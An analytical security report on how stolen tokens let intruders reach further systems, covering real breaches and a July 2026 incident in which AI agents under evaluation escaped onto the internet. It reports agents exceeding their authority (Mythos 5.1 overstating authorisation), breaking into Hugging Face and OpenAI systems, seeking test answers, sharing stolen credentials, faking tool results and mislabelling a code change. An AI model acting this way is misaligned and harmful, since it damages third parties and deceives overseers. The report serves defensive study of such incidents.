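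*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of tests that Anthropic published in April 2026, reports how often a single attack succeeded against an agent that controlled a computer. With extended thinking, the rate was 17.8 percent for Opus 4.6, 12 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.43 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. But 57.5 percent of the attacks in the mail assistant study succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, so a low rate in one test may not carry over to attacks designed for a particular kind of agent.

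Attackers can also try again. On another benchmark in the same summary, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6 percent of the time on the first attempt and 4.8 percent of the time within 100 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.6 percent chance, the rate within 100 attempts would be about 45 percent (1 − 0.994^100). The much lower result suggests that in most of the test situations the attacks failed however often they were repeated. Some Gemini models were much more vulnerable, with success rates of up to 75.6 percent within 100 attempts.

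Suppose that every successful injection against the hypothetical owner of seven accounts led to the takeover of all six reachable accounts. The owner would lose about 1.1 accounts per attempt on average at Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8 percent, compared with about 0.03 at Mythos Preview's rate. That forty-fold improvement is a good reason to use a newer model, although the owner would still lose six accounts in a successful attack.

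An agent that resists injection can still exceed its authority without being attacked. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at questioning claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. While trying to finish tasks, it sometimes worked around broken permission controls and overstated what the user had authorised.

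## Break-ins that spread through stolen tokens

Tests with invented credentials show what an agent will do with a secret, but not how far an intruder can get through real companies' systems. Reports of actual break-ins are better evidence of that. In most public cases from 2025 and 2026, people, or software they had launched, stole tokens from one service and used them to enter others. Few of these intruders started from a compromised agent, but a bearer token works for anyone who holds it, so an agent with the same tokens could have entered the same accounts. A hop is a move from one system into another that the intruder could not enter before.

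### Salesloft Drift

Salesloft, a sales software company, sells an AI chat agent called Drift. Its customers connect Drift to their other systems, especially Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers. Salesloft therefore held OAuth tokens for hundreds of companies in one place.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They downloaded code, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems, according to Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

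Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruders mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the intruders searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The Drift tokens gave access only to business records, but these included support cases, where people paste keys when something is broken. The intruders needed only permission to read the records to search them for credentials.

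One of the victims, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, searched its stolen support cases and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity with any of them and replaced them all. The intruders had copied the cases between 12 and 17 August, The Record reported, but Salesforce and Salesloft did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August. That gave the intruders at least six days to find and use the tokens. They may have missed them or been more interested in other victims' data.

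The intruders also had tokens for Drift's email integration, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in what Google called a very small number of accounts. The tokens gave direct access only to mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift, not to others at the same company. Larsen and colleagues do not report that anyone used these mailboxes to reset other accounts.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. On 28 August, 19 days after the intruders used the email tokens, Google announced that it had revoked them. The first revocation came three days after the intruders had finished copying Cloudflare's data, so it only prevented further access. Revoking the tokens by 11 August would have prevented the copying.

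### From Nx to Shai-Hulud

Nx, a tool for building software, is installed about six million times a week. According to Choda's summary of the case, attackers who had stolen the project's publishing token released malicious versions of Nx on npm on 26 August 2025. A hidden program in these versions collected credentials from each machine that installed one and posted them in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

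The usual figures for this theft, 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, come from GitGuardian (2025). The 1,079 is actually the number of public repositories in which at least one secret appeared over about 15 hours on 27 August. About half of the credentials still worked when GitGuardian tested them. GitHub soon deleted most of the repositories, but other criminals could have saved the contents first.

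The malicious program also tried to use AI coding tools on the victims' machines to find files that might contain secrets. It targeted the tools on 366 systems, but they produced the requested file on only 95 (26 percent). GitGuardian attributes the low rate largely to refusals, and some tools explicitly declined to help collect credentials. Others may have failed for ordinary technical reasons. A refusal gave the owner little protection, because the program also searched the usual places itself.

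On 28 August, the attackers used GitHub tokens from the first theft to make private repositories public. StepSecurity dates the first warning of this second wave to that evening, two days after the malicious versions appeared. GitGuardian counted 10,767 newly public repositories. Of these, 2,399 contained a total of 82,901 secrets, 11,168 of which worked.

This is a rare measurement of transitive reach in a real break-in. The first theft yielded just over 1,100 working credentials, and one more hop exposed about ten times as many. The increase is even larger if the starting count includes only the GitHub tokens that opened the repositories. However, some of the 82,901 secrets the attackers exposed may be repeats, and the figure doesn't measure what anyone went on to open with them.

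Many victims did not replace their tokens quickly enough. Three weeks later, a self-spreading program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud used leftover tokens from the Nx theft to get into more npm projects, according to Datadog Security Labs, which reports that the same group was probably responsible for both. The worm stole npm and GitHub tokens from each victim and used them to publish infected versions of the packages the victim maintained. Anyone who installed those packages could become the next victim. The worm also made private repositories public, as the Nx attackers had done.

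Such an attack has no fixed limit on the number of hops. Revoking a single token could not stop the worm, because each new victim had different tokens, and one forgotten publishing token could start the spread again. *Agent Authenticator* identifies the root cause as long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. GitGuardian inventoried the secrets of machines hit by a second version of the worm, which came two months after the first.

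### One broad GitHub token

An agent can also do damage with a token that no one has stolen. *Agent Authenticator* describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which an agent read instructions planted in a public GitHub repository. The agent then read its owner's private repositories and made their contents public.

The agent's token covered every repository its owner could open, so the attack reached the private code without any hops. Revoking the token would not have helped, because the code was public as soon as the agent posted it. A token restricted to the one public repository would have prevented the leak, but few of the working personal access tokens on the Shai-Hulud 2 machines were of a type that can be restricted this way.

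In Comment and Control, a 2026 case in the same paper, planted text hijacked several coding agents running on build servers. The agents leaked secrets stored in the repositories' build systems rather than private code. An attacker could try these secrets on other services, so the owner would have to stop the agent and revoke every exposed secret.

### AI agents that search public code

By late 2026, intruders were using their own AI agents to find and try leaked credentials. Many used ARTEX, a program for testing a company's defences in which a person sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Its developer released it for authorised testing on 26 July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026).

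Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes intruders whose agents searched GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application uses its secret to prove its identity, and can then use whatever standing permissions an organisation has given it. Someone who finds the secret can sign in as the application without a password or second factor, because no user is involved.

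The agents used the still-valid secrets to enter organisations' tenants, which are separate areas of Microsoft's cloud services. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reported that Microsoft saw a single internet address signing in to tenants this way from 28 October. In one case the intruders took data from storage accounts and Azure Key Vault, where companies keep keys and passwords, and used the victim's AI services. The activity overlapped with a campaign that the security company Todyl had described the day before, in which the intruder used valid credentials to reach the clients of IT service providers (Jones, 2026, *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients*).

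A hop that ends at a key vault is particularly damaging because the vault holds credentials for other systems. In a company's account access graph, the vault would be a node with arrows to many others. One leaked application secret could therefore put databases, storage and paid AI services at risk, even if the application itself had only a minor function.

In the fastest case, an agent began taking data from a key vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) adds that some of its requests to the vault failed at first, but it corrected the error without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later. The FBI reported that some other ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. GitGuardian sponsored the article and sells a remedy for slow revocation, but the timings come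 from Microsoft and the FBI.

The five minutes began when the agent started searching, not when the secret leaked, so they don't support the claim in the article's headline that agents now find secrets faster than teams can revoke them. The secret could have been public for months, as many are, and replacing it the day before the search would have protected the owner however fast the agent was. Speed matters more after the first successful sign-in, when the owner has almost no time to react before the intruder reaches the next store of credentials.

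It would be wrong to conclude that people no longer matter in these attacks. In another ARTEX campaign, which targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, a human operator steered the agents at key decisions, according to Zorz. (Nobody directed the ARTEX agent that broke into the software company WorkOS during a benchmark test, and "The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, credential by credential" examines an intrusion of that type.)

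ARTEX agents also start outside the organisation, with access only to public information. A compromised agent inside a company could start with the company's internal code. GitGuardian found secrets far more often in internal code than in public code, so such an agent may have less searching to do than the agents in Microsoft's report.

### The ConnectWise backup credential

ConnectWise sells software to IT service providers, including a service that backs up their clients' Microsoft 365 data. In October 2026, intruders obtained the backup application's own credential, which ConnectWise held. On 15 October, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, they used it to sign in to one client's tenant after another, a few seconds apart. According to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), the security company Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants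 by the following evening. Microsoft later attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and said the group had used ARTEX (*AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise*, 2026).

The credential gave broad access because it belonged to a backup service, which has to read every mailbox and file it copies and needs write access to restore them. In *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* (Palmer, 2026), Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps explained that the attacker inherited all of those permissions and didn't need a second authentication factor. An assistant that works across an entire company's mail and documents might need similarly broad permissions, so a thief with its credential could cause similar damage.

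The same internet address had tried to guess users' passwords at four law firms on the two previous days. The attempts locked two accounts, and Huntress saw no successful user sign-in. The firms' sign-in defences evidently worked, but they would not have applied to a sign-in by the backup application.

In one tenant, a second ConnectWise application gave itself the highest administrator role and then added new credentials to two other trusted applications, according to Heaton (2026), in *Your backup tool can read every mailbox. This week someone else did*. Each new credential gave the intruders another way in. ConnectWise warned customers that disabling the original applications would not remove such access, and told them to also look for added credentials, forwarding rules and changes to administrator roles.

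ConnectWise began investigating on 15 October, identified the misuse of its applications by 17 October and had taken several services offline by 19 October. The shutdown cut off the intruders' original route but left service providers' clients without those backups. At the time, ConnectWise had found no sign that anyone had taken its partners' backup data.

Some potential victims ruled themselves out quickly. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) describes Progressive Computing, a New York service provider that checked its customers within hours. One customer had a related ConnectWise product, but it was not the affected application, and someone had already disabled it. Removing an unused connection is much easier than checking everything an attacker might have reached through it.

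### Hops, breadth and revocation

| Case | Where the intruders started | What opened | Hops | What ended the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft's GitHub account | Drift's cloud environment, then customers' Salesforce data and a few mailboxes | 2 | Revocation, 12 days after the first known theft from Salesforce |
| Nx | The project's publishing token | Developers' machines, then private GitHub repositories | 2 | Each victim had to replace their own credentials |
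| Shai-Hulud | Tokens left over from Nx | Packages, then the machines and accounts of people who installed them | No fixed number | Each victim had to replace their own credentials |
| GitHub demonstration | An agent's broad token | Private repositories | 0 | Nothing; publication was immediate |
| Microsoft's November report | A leaked application secret | An organisation's tenant, including its stored keys | 1 | Each owner had to revoke their own secret |
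| ConnectWise | The backup application's credential | Clients' tenants, and other applications in at least one of them | 1 or 2 | ConnectWise had taken services offline within four days |

Most of the damage took only one or two hops, as it did for the hypothetical owner of seven accounts. The number of hops is also a poor guide to the number of victims. The GitHub demonstration and the ConnectWise theft both involved very short chains, but the demonstration involved a single owner and the theft at least 162 organisations.

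The number of victims depended more on how many customers' data a single theft could expose. ConnectWise had one credential that worked in every tenant where a customer had approved the application. Salesloft's customers each had their own tokens, but Salesloft stored them in one place, and the intruders took them together. Separate tokens let Google revoke particular users' email tokens, but they would have limited the theft only if Salesloft had also stored them separately.

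Binding the Drift tokens to a key in secure hardware might have helped more, because copies would then have been useless on the intruders' own machines. But the intruders had also been inside Drift's cloud environment, where they might have been able to use the tokens without copying them.

A customer would have had trouble seeing this risk in advance. An account access graph of the customer's own systems might include an arrow from Drift to Salesforce, but the break-in began two steps earlier, in a GitHub account that only Salesloft could inspect. The same problem arises with an agent that runs on its maker's servers. Somebody who breaks into those servers may be able to take the agent's tokens, even if the agent never obeys a malicious message.

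These cases suggest that fast revocation does more to prevent later hops than to prevent the first theft. At ConnectWise, the main series of sign-ins lasted 141 minutes, and in Microsoft's fastest case the intruder needed five minutes. Few companies could investigate and respond that quickly. But replacing the Nx tokens within three weeks was possible, and would have deprived Shai-Hulud of the leftover tokens it used to get into further projects.

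Only measures in place before the break-in can limit an attack faster than that. Narrowing permissions and removing unused applications both work even if nobody notices the attack. Short-lived tokens help less if the intruder can also steal a refresh token, as happened at Drift, or an application secret, since either can be used to get new tokens.

### Which break-ins become public

These cases can't be used to calculate how often a stolen token leads to further accounts. If a company revokes a stolen key before anybody uses it, neither the company nor journalists have much reason to write about it. *Agent Authenticator* states that it chose publicly analysed incidents that illustrated different kinds of failure. That selection makes sense for testing a design, but it can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

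Such selection can have a large effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that intruders steal 1,000 tokens and only 10 lead into another company. If reports are published on nine of those 10 cases and five of the other 990, then nine of the 14 published cases, or 64 percent, will describe a break-in that spread, although the true rate is 1 percent. Anyone who took the real published cases as typical would make the same kind of error.

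Publicly known failed steps mostly appear as details in reports of larger attacks that succeeded. Cloudflare's 104 unused tokens became known because the theft of its Salesforce data had succeeded, and the failed password guesses at the law firms became known because Huntress was investigating the same internet address. There are probably many similar failures that nobody connected to a famous case.

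Reports can also miss the later part of a chain. If someone uses a password from a stolen support case six months after the theft, the new victim may never learn where the password came from. The early steps can be unclear too. When Salesloft published its main findings in September 2025, it had not explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account, according to CyberScoop. Poor tracing may therefore understate how far thefts spread, although the selection of reported cases probably exaggerates how often they do.

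The public record of these thefts also depends on which victims disclose them. By September 2025, 22 companies had confirmed that the Drift theft affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025), about 3 percent of the 700 that Google had counted as potentially affected. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* reported that the security companies Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium were among the early ones. Such firms have the staff to investigate a theft and customers who expect an explanation, while a small business with the same losses might have neither.

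Sometimes the attackers make contact first. TechNadu's *Klue Supply Chain Breach* describes how staff at Huntress received extortion emails in June 2026 about company data stolen through Klue, another vendor. Extortion makes a theft harder to keep secret, so public reports may overrepresent thefts for ransom compared with quiet espionage.

The counts themselves vary widely, because each organisation counts something different:

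| Case | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | 22 companies that had confirmed an impact | More than 700 organisations potentially affected |
| Private repositories exposed after the Nx theft | At least 6,700 | 10,767 |
| ConnectWise | 162 tenants with confirmed unauthorised sign-ins | More than 2,250 tenants with attempted sign-ins |

The lower count for Nx comes from TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*, which also reports more than 1,700 affected users. GitGuardian counted 1,079 repositories, but both figures could be right because some victims' machines may have contained no secret that GitGuardian recognised.

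The ConnectWise figure rose from 162 to 173, and Huntress then found sign-in activity from the same address in almost 1,000 tenants, according to Heaton. Microsoft reported attempts against 2,250 tenants. Some headlines wrongly described all of these as hacked, which Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) corrected. Microsoft's figure is plausible as a count of attempts, because 2,250 sign-ins over 141 minutes is about one every four seconds, the pace Huntress observed, but it is not a count of organisations that lost data. The number of confirmed entries is more useful for estimating an agent's reach, though it is likely to be too low while an investigation is under way.

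## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, credential by credential

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models under a security evaluation got onto the internet without permission and looked for the answers to their test at Hugging Face. No person directed them. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reports that the company recovered records of 17,613 actions taken between 9 and 13 July.

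This is the best documented case of agents extending their own reach, because both companies published technical accounts and outsiders read the agents' reasoning. Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Around 95 percent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

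The agents extended their access in two ways. They presented keys or tokens that services accepted, and they exploited software flaws to make systems do things that none of their credentials permitted. An account access graph predicts only the first kind of access, because its arrows show what opens when all the software works as designed, so even a perfectly drawn graph could still miss a flaw that nobody has discovered.

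### Tokens that strangers had left in public

On 9 July, agents found a leaked credential in a public archive of pasted text. It belonged to a user of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The credential still worked, so the agents did not need to exploit a flaw in the service's systems. For the next four days, they kept files in the user's account, including credentials they had taken elsewhere.

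The next morning, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It checked that the accounts could write to the site, then posted the credentials on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the board made a credential that one agent found available to hundreds.

When agents share credentials, their reach has to be calculated from everything that any of them holds. This matters most where an account requires two things together, since two agents with one each could get in only by pooling them. Sharing also saves effort. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset.

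The leaked user tokens were probably more useful to these agents than they would have been to a person, who could have opened a free Hugging Face account instead. METR describes the agents trying to register, and OpenAI told METR that it had not observed them succeed. Hugging Face also rejected some of their requests as coming from bots.

The tokens gave the agents established accounts from which to upload data, but did not give them access to Hugging Face's production systems. Being able to upload data let them exploit a flaw. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a dataset uploaded by an agent caused a production worker to disclose some of its files, including credentials for the production environment. Those credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. That afternoon, another flaw let the agents run commands on a worker.

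### What the production credentials opened

The table follows the main steps in OpenAI's account. All times are in UTC.

| When | What opened | How |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 18:59 | One user's account at Organization 1 | Leaked credential |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Hugging Face user accounts | Leaked credentials |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker's files, with production credentials | Flaw, after an upload from a user account |
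| 11 July, 16:07 | The first of 41 workers | Flaw |
| 11 July, 21:06 | Hugging Face's messaging platform | Stolen token |
| Around midnight | A cluster (a group of machines run as one system) | Stolen connector credential |
| 12 July, 09:50 | Internal file storage | Token forged with a stolen signing key |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Hugging Face's VPN, its private network | Stolen VPN key |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Four private code repositories | Stolen repository key, through the VPN |

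Only two of the nine steps relied on a flaw, but most of the later steps depended on those two. If Hugging Face had fixed both flaws on 10 July and the agents had found no others, the leaked credentials would have given the agents access only to several users' accounts and whatever private data those accounts could access. A credential map that started from the leaked tokens would therefore have missed most of the damage.

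An analyst who drew a map starting from a compromised worker would have predicted most of the intrusion without knowing which flaw the agents would find. The analyst would only have needed to assume that somebody might get into the machine, then follow the credentials available from it. The calculation is the same as for the owner of seven accounts, except that it starts from a worker instead of the mailbox.

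One step fits neither category. An agent took full control of the machine one of the workers ran on by using permissions that the worker's account already had. The software was working as configured, but the permissions were too broad. A map would include this step only if it listed each machine account's permissions as well as the keys that people hold.

Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, a blog post from a security vendor, lists the weak credentials involved, including a database password that never changed and a single connector credential that worked across clusters with full administrator rights. Like the ConnectWise backup credential, the connector credential gave access to many systems. With it, the agents listed about 54 destinations and, according to OpenAI, got administrator-level but read-only access to one cluster. The two accounts are compatible because Anzenna describes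 what the credential permitted and OpenAI describes what the agents did with it.

The signing key let its holder make new tokens that the service would accept, whereas an ordinary token gives only the access its issuer chose. An agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The user did not have to leak anything, and changing their password would probably not have prevented the download. Hugging Face had to replace the key.

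By the afternoon of 12 July, the agents also had production database credentials, three types of messaging token, a cloud service key and dozens of API keys for other companies' services. Each of those API keys was a possible route to another company, so the agents could have reached more systems than they entered.

Access to the code repositories required both a repository key and a connection from inside the private network. The network requirement added little protection as a second factor because the agents found both the repository key and the VPN key among secrets stored in Hugging Face's clusters.

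Hugging Face had a better chance of stopping the agents before they used the VPN key. They found the repository key at 19:32 on 11 July and the VPN key 46 minutes later, but did not join the VPN until the following night, which gave Hugging Face more than 26 hours to replace the VPN key. Microsoft's fastest case took five minutes from start to finish. Because the agents still had access to the clusters, replacing the key would have helped only if the new one was stored where they couldn't read it. These events fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

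### What stopped the agents

Most of the 17,613 actions failed, according to Hugging Face's account as reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). In the best example of a limit on a credential, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a temporary credential belonging to a production machine. The agent could read information about that machine and the worker on it, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

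The narrow permissions worked as intended here, but they restricted only that credential. Other agents used different production access to read stored secrets, so the refusal delayed one agent without protecting the secrets.

SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, a security vendor's summary, reports that Hugging Face's main database blocked the agents' attempts to connect because it accepted connections only from approved networks. A graph that showed a database password as enough to open the database would have overstated the agents' reach, because the password worked only from those networks. The same kind of restriction failed to protect the code repositories after the agents got a VPN key, so its value depends on where the owner stores the credentials for the approved network.

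Human review may have helped once. On 13 July, an agent used a stolen key to alter a private repository and propose the change as a draft. METR says the agent gave the change an innocuous and inaccurate description. Nobody merged it, and it never reached a release. But the proposal triggered an automated run that executed some of the agent's code. Requiring human approval for merges does not prevent this, because the run happens before that approval.

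Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and revoked the credentials it knew about. Some agents noticed, and one told the others that its Hugging Face token was no longer valid. A few decided to wait for service to resume. The revocation worked, but the agents had already copied the code.

Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had also stopped running by then, for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face. They all stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 recovered actions for 11 July and 3,892 for 12 July. The published extent of the intrusion therefore doesn't show how far the credentials could have taken the agents, since some agents might have gone further had they kept running.

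OpenAI argues that its released products are safer than the agents in the test, which ran without the usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with OpenAI's production instructions and software. This is good evidence about how likely such an attack is, but it doesn't show what an agent could access with a stolen signing key.

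### Leftover keys inside OpenAI

On 19 July, agents gained deep access to OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but credentials played a similar role in both.

Agents running on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a store that anyone on the network could read without signing in. They used the key to create a new administrator token. OpenAI points out that agents that can do this don't need to leave hidden software behind, because they can let themselves back in. The tokens left over from the Nx theft posed the same problem, except that a leftover signing key can produce any number of new tokens.

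The agents also took tokens from a machine they had broken into and used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. That tool had already raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI says the agents read the secrets at 14:43 and that responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37, more than five hours after the alert.

Weeks before the intrusion, these agents were already using credentials they came across. On 13 May, an agent that could not find a file used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token to look for it, and on 26 May others used six more. OpenAI has no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July attack. METR found that over 90 percent of the agents already on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that the agents recognised it as outside their task. This result isn't comparable with Lim and Neo's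 finding that agents seldom used a colleague's credential. Lim and Neo tested agents in ordinary coding sessions, while the attack involved a very persistent model surrounded by peers urging it on.

### Where the accounts differ

The clearest disagreement is over the number of user credentials. OpenAI reports 14 valid tokens with permission to write, while METR reports that the same agent "quickly found two working credentials". METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither explains the difference. The agent mentions multiple accounts in its reasoning, which is consistent with both numbers. OpenAI's figure seems more reliable, because METR's remit was to study the agents' behaviour, not the extent of the compromise. Either way, one working token might have been enough for the upload.

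They also disagree about what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as trying to steal solutions. METR concludes that they were mainly looking for clues to how the automatic scorer worked, since many already believed that their tasks were impossible. If METR is right, the agents had little use for a messaging account or a payroll file, so they may have left alone much of the data that another intruder would have stolen.

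According to SOC Prime, OpenAI first said that its models had breached Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face later reconstructed the intrusion and found that the models had instead read a smaller internal database, which held five datasets apparently related to the tests, and had not reached the main one.

Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions a limited set of internal datasets and "several credentials used by our services". OpenAI later listed dozens of keys and four code repositories. Anyone who relied on the first statement would have greatly underestimated the damage. Hugging Face was still investigating when it wrote the statement, so there is no reason to suspect concealment.

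Accounts of the revoked credentials also differ. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI asked for help revoking the Hugging Face credentials it had found and learned that they were already revoked. OpenAI's more specific report says that Hugging Face had already rotated two of them. The difference bears on whether the first round of revocation was complete. The match between the credentials OpenAI found and those Hugging Face had already revoked also helped the two companies realise that they were investigating the same incident.

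METR's report is independent but not a full check on either company. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and METR relied on the companies' timelines for some technical details of the intrusion. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that it made mistakes and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Their findings on how agents shared credentials are still strong, because they could trace messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

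### What "no evidence" can establish

Hugging Face reports finding no evidence that the agents tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that OpenAI saw no sign of wider harm to the other services involved, or to "other accounts" on them.

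How reassuring such a finding is depends on how likely the investigators were to find traces if the thing had happened. Let p be the chance of misuse before the investigation and d the chance that the investigation would have detected it. If the investigators find nothing, and assuming they never raise a false alarm, the remaining chance of misuse is:

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

As an invented example, suppose that p, the chance of misuse before anyone checks the logs, is 20 percent. If misuse would show up in the logs nine times in ten, finding none lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If it would show up only three times in ten, the chance is still about 15 percent. A report that no misuse was found can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how likely misuse was to show up in the logs.

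The value of d may be fairly high for changes to Hugging Face's published software, because the company can compare the files with known good copies. It says it verified that its software supply chain was clean, which is a stronger claim than having seen nothing wrong. For a stolen API key, d could be close to zero, because another company holds the records of its use and may not know to check them. The 17,613 recovered actions don't settle this, since nobody can count the actions that left no record.

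The agents had also been working on ways to falsify records. METR found faked tool results in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the examples it found were small tests that were easy to spot. It saw no agent succeed in deleting its history, but it could not rule out that one had.

OpenAI's statement about "other accounts" is also worded narrowly, since it leaves out the accounts whose credentials the agents did use, such as the one at Organization 1. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove that the agents lacked access to publish one. They could certainly write to at least one private repository, because they proposed a change to it. Evidence that the agents left something alone therefore doesn't reduce the blast radius.

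### Credentials in the Claude incidents

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. The Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

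The misconfiguration explains how the models got online, but not how they got into the outside systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Publishing a package normally requires an account, so the model probably used a credential, but the account could have been its own or somebody else's. The leaked tokens extended the model's reach at Hugging Face, but this upload is not evidence that a found credential did the same here.
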